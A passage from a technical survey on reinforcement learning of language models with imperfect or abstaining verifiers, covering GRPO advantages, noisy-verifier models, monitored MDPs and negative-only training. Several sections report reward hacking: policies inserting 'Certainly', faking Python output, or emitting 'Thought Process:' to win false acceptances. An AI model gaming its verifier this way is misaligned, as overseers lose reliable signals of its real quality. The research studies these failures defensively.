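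Singha also reports that this kind of caution delayed learning. At first, the goal was as unfamiliar as the trap, so the agent discounted both, and it settled on the goal only after about 400 of the 500 training episodes. In a grid, a good option becomes familiar with enough training. The smallest grid has 36 squares and four possible moves, so 500 episodes of 40 steps are enough to try each move in each square more than 100 times. But a policy that writes arguments hardly ever produces the same text twice, so a correct but unusual argument may never become familiar enough to escape the penalty.

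A larger test used two simulated walking robots, but its results are ambiguous. On one robot, ordinary methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. Singha counts the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, because a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements averaged 108. The return alone doesn't show whether a robot is exploiting the simulator or walking faster, and an overly cautious agent would also have a low return.

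The approach depends on an assumption, which Singha states explicitly, that the error in the reward is large only where uncertainty is large. The grids were built so that this was true of the raters. With real arguments, raters who all miss the same flaw will agree, and the method would count their agreement as evidence that the reward is reliable.

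## How a withheld verdict changes what the policy learns

A withheld verdict leaves the output without a score, unlike an uncertainty or novelty penalty, which lowers the score. The trainer can treat the output as rejected, give it a fixed value $c$ between rejection and acceptance, drop it from the batch, estimate the missing reward, or send it to a more expensive judge.

### When training reinforces an abstained output

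A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws $n$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. In its simplest form, the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for output $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group (the baseline) and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes $y_i$ more probable. Training therefore reinforces an output if its reward is above the average and discourages it if its reward is below. The difference $r_i - \bar r$ is the output's advantage.

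Let an acceptance pay 1, a rejection 0 and an abstention $c$. If the verifier accepts $A$ of the outputs and abstains on $U$, the average is $(A + cU)/n$. Training reinforces the abstained outputs exactly when $c$ exceeds this average, which simplifies to

$$c > \frac{A}{n-U}.$$

The right-hand side is the acceptance rate among the outputs that got a verdict.

When an abstention earns a reward of $c = 0.5$, its effect on training depends on the other outputs in the group. If the verifier accepts four of eight outputs, rejects two and abstains on two, the average reward is 0.625. The abstained outputs have an advantage of −0.125, so training mildly discourages them. If it accepts one, rejects five and abstains on two, the average is 0.25 and their advantage is +0.25, so the policy learns to write more arguments that the verifier can't judge. If it accepts none, rejects six and abstains on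 two, training reinforces only the abstained outputs. A value of $c$ that is harmless on easy questions is therefore harmful on hard ones, where a developer most wants the verifier to abstain.

Scoring abstentions as rejections ($c = 0$) avoids this, because zero is never above the average. Dropping the abstained outputs and averaging over the rest is equivalent to setting $c$ to the acceptance rate among judged outputs. The abstained outputs then have zero advantage, and their probability changes only indirectly, through the updates on other outputs. Hu and colleagues' rule of skipping the update when the verifier gives no verdict is an example of this approach.

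Dropping the outputs that the verifier abstains on is neutral only if the baseline comes from the same prompt. Suppose a trainer averages over an easy question with 90% acceptance and an equally common hard one with 10%. The baseline is then 50%, so judged attempts at the hard question have an average advantage of −0.4, while dropped outputs have an advantage of zero. Training therefore tends to make judgeable answers to the hard question less likely, and answers that the verifier can't judge more likely.

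Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps every sign within a group but changes how much each group counts. In a group of two, with one judged attempt, one abstained output and $c = 0.7$, the attempt beats the abstention by 0.3 when it succeeds and loses by 0.7 when it fails. Without the division, attempts therefore gain on average only if they succeed more than 70% of the time. With the division, wins and losses count equally, so the threshold becomes 50% for any $c$ between 0 and 1. *Honesty Is a Race* notes that the size of this shift depends on the group size and on how success rates vary between questions.

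### Rewards that rise with difficulty

Since no single $c$ suits every question, it seems natural to vary it, and researchers have done this for policies that abstain by answering "I don't know". In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then derive a better abstention reward of $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempts that are correct. If rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this becomes $1 - \hat p$. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for search agents. Its reward for abstaining is one minus a scaled estimate of the policy's chance of success, measured before training, with a penalty subtracted when the policy starts to collapse into one behaviour.

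These rules reward abstention most on the hardest questions. That makes sense when the policy abstains, because an honest "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer. Applying them to a verifier's abstentions would be harmful, because an argument the verifier can't judge may be confidently wrong, and the rules would increase the policy's reward for writing one. In the group with one acceptance and five rejections, $1 - \hat p$ is 0.83, and the advantage of writing such an argument rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

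*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed abstention reward to represent how useful a fallback is. When the policy abstains, it stops writing, and the fallback either refuses or defers to another system. Adjusting the reward controls how often the policy abstains. A positive reward $c$ for a verifier's abstentions would need a similar justification, such as a person who will read the argument and find it useful.

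Rewarding abstentions also weakens the signal from other outputs. In the group with one acceptance, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accepted output's advantage from 0.875 to 0.75. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. When they put their variable reward directly into GRPO, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with a fixed reward of zero, though they ran each version only once. To avoid the problem, they first compute all advantages with the fixed reward, then adjust only those of the abstained outputs.

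### A sure payment against an uncertain one

*Honesty Is a Race* studies a setup similar to a fixed $c$. A model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this. No finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct", so that answer receives a fixed reward $b$, whether or not it is right. A counterexample receives a reward $r$ if it works, which happens with probability $p$. On a buggy function, training favours the false answer "correct" when $b > pr$. With $r = 1$ and $b = c$, this is the condition derived above.

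The success rate $p$ changes during training. If only valid counterexamples earn the reward, the model gets better at finding them, and $pr$ may rise above $b$ before the model stops trying. But if the model switches entirely to the unchecked answer first, it has no attempts left to learn from. The race in the paper's title is between these two outcomes. In the experiments, some runs that started just below the threshold recovered, and none that started above it collapsed. The paper therefore suggests starting with a generous reward for checkable attempts and reducing it relative to the guaranteed reward only after the success rate has risen. For an abstaining verifier, this would mean starting with $c = 0$ and raising it, if at all, only once the acceptance rate is safely above the new value.

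What a policy learns on hard questions may also spread to easy ones. In one of the paper's tasks, which uses logic puzzles, an update on one kind of item at first moved the model's verdict on the other kind almost as much, as if it had shifted a single shared bias. A policy that learned to answer hard questions in ways the verifier can't judge could start to write that way on questions it can answer.

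### How much a noisy verifier can teach

The choice between using a doubtful verdict and discarding it depends on how much a policy can learn from an unreliable verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this with two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index,

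$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. With rewards of 1 and 0, it is also the average advantage of a correct output minus that of a wrong one. Let $w$ be the share of a policy's outputs to some prompt that are wrong, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, GRPO changes $w$ at the rate

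$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Wrong outputs die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero there is no systematic change, so Rad and colleagues describe this point as a phase transition. For positive $J$, errors in the verifier slow learning but don't change where it ends. Learning also stops if $w = 1$, because training can't reinforce correct outputs that the policy never produces. A KL penalty smooths the transition, so the policy settles at an intermediate error rate, which is below its starting rate for positive $J$ and above it for negative $J$.

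To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped unit test results. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 12.8%. After 1,410 steps, it was 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$, 13.4% with $J = 0$ and 0.2% with $J = -0.1$. The runs were too short to confirm that a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

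Two verifiers with the same $J$ can give different results. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The division by $\sigma$ explains part of the difference. If the policy solved every problem 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma$ would start at about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Each acceptance gets more weight when acceptances are rare. Late in training, when most outputs are correct, $J/\sigma$ is instead larger with only false positives.

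### The 1,000 arguments again

In the invented example, the verifier without abstention accepts 540 of 600 correct arguments and 80 of 400 wrong ones, so $J = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$. Rad and colleagues' run at $J = 0.7$ had the same error rates. If the verifier abstains on all unfamiliar arguments and the trainer scores abstentions as rejections, the acceptance rates fall to 0.75 and 0.05, and $J$ is still 0.70. Abstaining stops the verifier from accepting 90 of the 600 correct arguments and 60 of the 400 wrong ones, 15% of each. $J$ would have risen only if the share had been larger for the wrong arguments. The abstaining verifier makes fewer false positives and more false negatives, a trade that gave slightly better results in the runs at $J = 0.3$.

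$J$ is $0.90 - 0.07 = 0.83$ on the 800 familiar arguments and $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$ on the 200 unfamiliar ones. Abstaining on the unfamiliar arguments therefore discards verdicts that are weak but still useful on average.

The table shows the average advantage of each kind of argument if all 1,000 are attempts at the same question and share a baseline. In the last row, the second judge makes no mistakes.

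| Treatment of unfamiliar arguments | Familiar, correct | Familiar, wrong | Unfamiliar, correct | Unfamiliar, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the verdict anyway | +0.28 | −0.55 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Score as rejection | +0.43 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Fixed value $c = 0.5$ | +0.33 | −0.50 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Drop | +0.31 | −0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Send to a second judge | +0.33 | −0.50 | +0.43 | −0.57 |

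The sum of the advantages of all the correct arguments roughly measures how strongly training pushes the policy towards them. This sum is 168 if the trainer uses every verdict and 156 if it drops the unfamiliar arguments. The rise in $J$ from 0.70 to 0.83 is therefore misleading, because $J$ excludes the 200 outputs the policy no longer learns from. A perfect second judge would raise the sum to 208.

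Scoring abstentions as rejections also gives a total of 168, but it discourages unfamiliar arguments equally, whether they are correct or wrong. It also rewards the policy more for disguising a wrong argument. Suppose the verifier can't detect a certain flaw in any form and accepts 60% of the arguments that contain it. Rewriting such an argument in familiar form raises its expected advantage from −0.47 to +0.13 when abstentions count as rejections, but only from 0 to +0.01 when the trainer drops them.

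### When it pays to discard a useful signal

Rad and colleagues' model assumes that the verifier errs at random, at rates that don't depend on how the argument is written. If so, discarding verdicts with $J = 0.30$ only slows learning. But a real verifier tends to make the same mistake each time it sees the same trick. Suppose it accepted 60 of the 100 unfamiliar wrong arguments because those 60 used a trick that always works, and that it always rejects the other 40. $J$ is still 0.30 for unfamiliar arguments and 0.70 overall. But the trick now earns a reward of 1 every time, while correct arguments earn only 0.9 on average, so training favours the trick. As the trick spreads, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ falls to −0.10.

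Discarding unfamiliar verdicts prevents this, but in the example it also removes about 7% of the push towards correct arguments. That is worthwhile if the policy is likely to find such a trick and can still answer the question with familiar arguments. Measuring $J$ once, before training, can't show whether the policy will find one. Rad and colleagues say that their equation allows error rates that change over time, but their experiments kept the rates fixed. A developer would have to keep measuring $J$ separately on unfamiliar arguments, because the problem doesn't show in the overall figure at first. If the verifier accepted all 100 of the unfamiliar wrong arguments, $J$ would be −0.10 on unfamiliar arguments but still 0.60 overall.

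Abstaining on unfamiliar arguments is a bad trade when the correct arguments are unfamiliar. If the policy can solve a question only with a new idea, every familiar argument the verifier accepts is a false positive. Abstaining on the rest leaves training with nothing correct to reinforce, so the verifier's remaining errors determine what the policy learns. In this case, a weak signal on unfamiliar arguments would be better than none.

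### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Scoring, dropping and estimating are all ways of handling a reward that the trainer can't see. Reinforcement learning has a formal model of this situation, called a monitored Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a monitor that controls whether the agent sees the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses $r^e$ for the environment's reward and $\bot$ for what the agent sees when that reward is unobserved. The monitor has its own states and actions, and using it may earn the agent a negative reward. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of all rewards, including the hidden ones. For example, if a human supervisor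 who gives the rewards leaves the room, the agent stops seeing them but should still do the same task.

On this view, an abstention carries no information about quality, so scoring it as zero mistakes unknown quality for bad quality. The model also assumes a truthful monitor, which either reveals the true reward or hides it. A verifier meets this demanding assumption only if every verdict it gives is correct, so the guarantees that follow don't cover confident errors.

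An agent can learn the best policy if every reward is visible in at least some circumstances. If even one reward is never visible, the agent can't distinguish between environments that differ only in that reward, and no amount of experience guarantees the best policy. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that does best in the worst of those environments, where every never-observable reward takes its lowest possible value. In their example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Because the agent assumes the worst about what is on the left, it goes up, even if the treasure is there.

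This gives a principled reason to score abstentions as rejections, but only for arguments that no available judge could ever assess. If a judge could assess them with extra effort, assuming the worst from the start is a mistake, because the agent would avoid anything whose reward is hard to observe and never learn what that reward is. Assuming the best fails too, because the agent would keep returning to rewards that it can never see. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent alternates between seeking out rewards it hasn't yet observed and acting on what it knows while assuming the worst about the rest. They prove that the number of steps it needs to get close to the cautious optimum grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions that the agent can visit repeatedly.

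In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) explain in more detail why optimism fails. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one far away. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pressed the button, it never sees the low reward that would otherwise correct its estimate, and it repeats the choice forever. Parisi and colleagues instead make the agent regularly go to whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, whatever reward it expects there. This method converges to the best policy if the agent can reach every combination, every reward is visible somewhere and the monitor is truthful.

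### Filling in the missing reward

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compared three treatments of hidden rewards. A simulated robot on a 10-by-10 grid earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. At each step, it could give up 0.2 points to see its reward. The best policy is to learn the task and then stop checking the reward.

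When the researchers counted hidden rewards as zero, the robot never stopped paying to be observed, because being observed became valuable in itself even though it added nothing to the true reward. When they dropped the steps with hidden rewards, the robot paid whenever it watered. When they trained a neural network on the visible rewards and used its predictions for the hidden ones, the robot soon stopped paying and earned the most. If a verifier's abstentions count as rejections, the policy has the same incentive as the robot trained with zeros, and it will give up a better argument for one that gets a verdict.

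The predictions also worked where the robot could never see its rewards. In a room with monitoring only in the left half, it learned to water plants properly in both halves. The researchers then placed cacti only in the unmonitored half and deducted a point for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants. Its inputs marked the cacti as different, but no reward it observed had trained the network to treat them differently.

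A new kind of misleading argument is unfamiliar to the verifier, as a cactus would be to a reward model trained on other plants. If the trainer replaces an abstention with the verifier's best guess, the policy gets the reward that the abstention was supposed to withhold. Mohammedalamen and Bowling made the reward estimate for a plant-watering robot more cautious by training 500 reward models and optimizing the policy against the worst of a random sample of ten. For one type of unfamiliar plant, this cut watering to about a fifth of its previous rate, while the robot watered familiar plants slightly more than before. As with any ensemble, this method would still miss errors that all the models share.

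### Paying to see a reward

A second model covers the option of consulting a more expensive judge. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fixed query cost. Unseen rewards still count, but an agent that does something bad without looking "will not be *knowingly* punished", as Schulze and Evans (2018) write in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Their motivating case is a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000.

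An agent learns more slowly when it must give up reward to observe the result of a choice. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with always making the best choice and never querying. When the agent chooses among several options over $n$ rounds and automatically sees the reward of each choice it makes, worst-case regret grows as $n^{1/2}$. When each query subtracts $q$ from its reward, worst-case regret grows as $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The difference arises because telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If observations are automatic, each try of the worse option loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. If each observation requires a query, the total loss is about $q/\Delta^2$. A developer who relies on an expensive judge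 should therefore expect small differences in quality to remain unresolved between arguments on which the verifier abstained.

When an agent must give up some reward for each query that shows it a reward, the usual exploration methods never lead it to query. Schulze and Evans point out that an optimistic agent plans as if its hopeful guesses about the rewards were true, so it has no reason to query. An agent that learns the average return of each action finds that acting with a query always returns less than taking the same action without one. Krueger and colleagues add that weighing each query separately also fails, since one more observation rarely changes which option seems best. Their own rule estimates how many queries it would take to change the agent's choice, and the agent queries only if the total reward it would give up is small compared with the expected loss from settling now.

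When the verifier abstains on an argument during policy training, the trainer should decide whether to send it to the second judge. If the policy lost reward for each referral, it would learn to avoid arguments that need one, which has the same effect as penalizing abstentions.

Krueger and colleagues show that, when the rewards don't change, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. After a round without a query, the agent knows no more than before and has less time to use anything a later query would reveal. The assumption of unchanging rewards fails for a policy in training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of arguments whose quality nobody has measured. The trainer would have to start querying again whenever the arguments on which the verifier abstains change.

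Some queries are worthless at any time. Schulze and Evans describe a chain of states with a single fork at the end, where knowing the rewards along the chain can't help because the agent passes through every state in it whatever it decides. Similarly, in GRPO, if all eight outputs in a group rest on the same doubtful lemma and the second judge's verdict on it would shift all eight rewards by the same amount, the baseline cancels the shift and the policy learns nothing from the verdict. The second judge is more useful on groups in which some outputs depend on the doubtful step and others avoid it.

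## Training runs with faulty, one-sided and audited verifiers

A verifier's errors become more common during training if the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained language models against it. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the right answer and track how often the policy was actually correct.

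### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Some of their verifiers flipped a fixed share of verdicts at random. Others made systematic errors, which depend on the answer's text, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in one attempt.

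| Verifier's error | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in the most common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
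| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as in Rad and colleagues' runs, although OLMo 3 lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the policy began its answers with that word and still worked through the sum. Once nearly every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer gave a signal for improvement. When "python" was the trigger, the policy learned to write code followed by made-up output, and its arithmetic collapsed. A check with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed the same pattern.

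The plateaus are less impressive than they look in the table. The untrained Qwen3 already solved 53.3% of the problems at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words more strongly. Much of the gain from training therefore came from more consistently giving answers the model could already find.

To explain why one word led to a plateau and another to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. They then trained OLMo 3 with about 60 verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. The table shows four of these phrases.

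| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its instructions. When the rewarded phrase was rarer, the policy stopped using it before learning to exploit it. The policy used phrases associated with correct answers more often when they were rewarded, but it kept doing arithmetic alongside them. The harm therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it was not harmed by the verifier that rewarded that word and ruined the other two models.

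A verifier doesn't have to catch every exploit. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trick work only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting it, even though the trick initially yielded more reward than honest attempts, which succeeded only about 20% of the time. Presumably the policies learned arithmetic before they had written enough Python for training to reinforce the trick. A verifier that scores abstentions as rejections might therefore be useful even if it abstains on only half the instances of a trick, provided the policy can learn to do the task properly.

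Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little harm. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo 3 added repetitive English words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both went on to learn the task. Scoring abstention as rejection creates the same kind of false negatives, so this result is encouraging, but only where the policy can put a correct answer into a form that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything from one domain, the policy gets no signal there and its performance in that domain can at best stay the same.

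### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

Accepting numbers close to the right answer is a natural kind of error, because many real checkers allow for rounding. Egashira and colleagues first accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, then halved the range by accepting only those above the right answer or only those below it. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial false-positive rate was lower, but the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo 3.

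Their explanation is that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's small errors fall equally on both sides of whatever number it aims at. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, the policy is safest aiming at 100, the middle of the range, although it gets no extra reward for being more precise within that range. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, about half of the near misses fail when the policy aims at 100, so training pushes it to aim at 105, which is the wrong number.

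Abstention could also make a verifier's errors one-sided. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts some arguments that overstate their conclusions and some that understate them, and its developer trains it to abstain on the understatements. The verifier now makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones all push the policy toward overstatement.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, one option is to keep every verdict and correct the update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Let $\rho_0$ be the false-positive rate, $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate and $\tilde r$ the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces the verdict with

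$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets about −0.17. The verifier accepts correct outputs 70% of the time, so their average reward is 1, while wrong outputs average 0. The correction divides by Youden's index $J$, so when the verifier is barely informative, the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

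The forward correction needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies the gradient for each accepted output by $\rho_1$ and the gradient for each rejected output by $\rho_1 - 1$, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average weight is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$ for a correct output and $0.1 \times 0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = -0.6$ for a wrong one. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong outputs and has no direct effect on correct ones, which become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

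The backward correction only shifts and rescales the two possible rewards, so GRPO would cancel it when it subtracts the baseline and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after these steps. Even then, Egashira and colleagues describe the result as effectively a change in the learning rate, so it can help when learning is slow but can't stop the model from learning the wrong thing.

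Both corrections, like Rad and colleagues' model, assume that error rates don't depend on how an output is written. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and treat the two rates as averages.

### Appeals against rejections

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate of a rule-based checker that compares each final answer with an answer key. During training, a small language model rechecks a random share of the rejected answers. If it rechecks a tenth of them and overturns four rejections, they estimate that the checker wrongly rejected 40 answers. They divide this number by the estimated total of correct answers, accepted and wrongly rejected, to get the false-negative rate. The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is nearly true of rule-based checkers for mathematics.

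Estimating a conservative verifier's false-negative rate doesn't recover what the verifier loses by rejecting correct arguments. Suppose the abstaining verifier from the invented example scores its 200 abstentions as rejections. It then accepts 470 of the 1,000 arguments and rejects 530, of which 150 are correct. If a perfect second judge rechecks a random tenth of the rejections, it overturns about 15. Scaled up to all the rejections, that gives an estimated false-negative rate of 150/620, or 24%, very close to the true rate of 25%. But the forward correction then gives every accepted argument a weight of +0.24 and every rejected one −0.76. A correct familiar argument gets +0.14 on average, while a correct unfamiliar argument always gets −0.76, the same as a rejected wrong one. The correction assumes that all correct arguments are equally likely to be rejected, which is false when the verifier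 abstains on unfamiliar ones.

Overturning individual rejections can recover more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker, of which 38.5% were correct, mostly written in a different language, format or notation. Sending each rejection to TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. In these cases, TinyV only had to recognize that two expressions such as 12/36 and 1/3 are equal. For an unfamiliar argument without an answer key, it would have to judge the argument itself, which the verifier could not do.

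Appeals also give the policy another judge to exploit when either judge can approve an output. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting incorrect ones. They describe a training run against a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

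Using appeals only to estimate the verifier's false-negative rate is safer if a policy learns to fool the second judge. Fooling the judge would raise the estimated rate for all outputs. If the estimate came close to 100%, the weight on rejected outputs would fall almost to zero, so training would stop penalizing errors but wouldn't reward fooling the judge.

The measured gains from the corrections are moderate. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised Cai and colleagues' average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the errors came from wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can exploit.

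### Training on rejections alone

Developers can also distrust every acceptance. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes all the available tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, treat such an acceptance as no verdict, so their verifier in effect either rejects an output or abstains. Their method, NOPO, handles each prompt as follows.

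1. Sample 16 outputs and run the available checks.
2. If the checks reject all 16, skip the prompt.
3. Otherwise, lower the probability of each rejected output, with a strength proportional to the share of the group that passed.
4. Weaken this push as an output becomes less likely than it was before training.

In symbols, training minimizes

$$\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

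where $c$ of the $n$ outputs passed and $\beta$ controls how soon the push weakens. With their value of 0.1, the push halves once an output is about 59,000 times less likely than before training. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this takes a fall of only about 1% in the probability of each token.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of programming problems, one of logic puzzles and one of competition mathematics. The programming checks were the few public tests that come with each problem. The puzzle checks covered only format and permitted values. The mathematics checker was the policy's own starting model, instructed to reject a solution only if it found a specific mistake that changed the answer. The table gives the checks' accuracy before training for the smaller model. The last column compares NOPO with GRPO on the share of problems with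 at least one correct output out of 16.

| Problems | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among passed | Wrong outputs rejected | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% | +6.7 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% | +3.4 points |
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% | +3.6 points |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% | +5.0 points |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% | +0.9 points |

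NOPO helped even when most of the outputs that passed were wrong. It helped least on competition mathematics, where the judge's rejections were reliable but rare. The larger model's judge rejected only 8.8% of wrong solutions, and NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO there. Competition mathematics was the only test in which a language model judged reasoning in prose, so it is the closest to verifying arguments. If a judge rejects only when it can name a definite error, its rejections can be trusted, but the policy gets very few of them to learn from.

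The results in the table come from the same problems used in training, although training never used the full tests or answer keys. Xu and colleagues also tested the smaller model, trained on CodeContests, on three other sets of programming problems. On average, it solved 29.5% of them within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% before training.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, and a rejection doesn't indicate which. Xu and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty of learning from rejections. If the policy moves away from one wrong answer, it may move to another, which training then suppresses, so NOPO skips prompts where every output failed. For the larger model, removing the weight based on the share of outputs that passed lowered the average score from 52.1% to 49.4%. Even with these measures,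 long runs could make the outputs increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues evaluated the last version saved before this happened.

NOPO avoids rewarding false positives directly, but it doesn't stop them from gaining. Let $a$ be the probability that an output for some prompt passes the checks. Rejection has probability $1-a$, so making it less likely makes passing more likely by the same amount. In the simplest form of GRPO, a rejected output has an advantage of $-c/n$. At the start of training, NOPO gives it exactly the same push and leaves out GRPO's push on the outputs that passed. Averaged over all the groups the policy could sample, the two updates are then

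$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{n-1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\, a, \qquad \text{NOPO: } \frac{n-1}{n}\,a\,\nabla_\theta\, a.$$

For any single prompt, both point in the direction that makes passing more likely, whether the outputs that pass are correct or not.

The methods still differ in practice. NOPO puts more weight on prompts that the policy often passes, and its updates shrink as rejected outputs become rarer. GRPO raises the probability of sampled outputs that passed, while NOPO lowers the probability of sampled outputs that failed and spreads the freed probability over all other outputs. This may explain why the policies trained with NOPO gave more varied answers. On CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% of the problems in a single attempt, NOPO 26.9% and the model before training 25.0%. With 512 attempts, GRPO solved 48.5%, NOPO 67.0% and the model before training 51.1%.

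NOPO's advantage therefore depends on having a way to pick the correct output out of many. The full test suite did this in the evaluation, but a developer who needs NOPO has only incomplete checks. The share of wrong programs among those that passed did fall from 20.7% to 16.6% after NOPO, while it rose after GRPO, but the method doesn't guarantee such a fall.

### What training observations can't reveal

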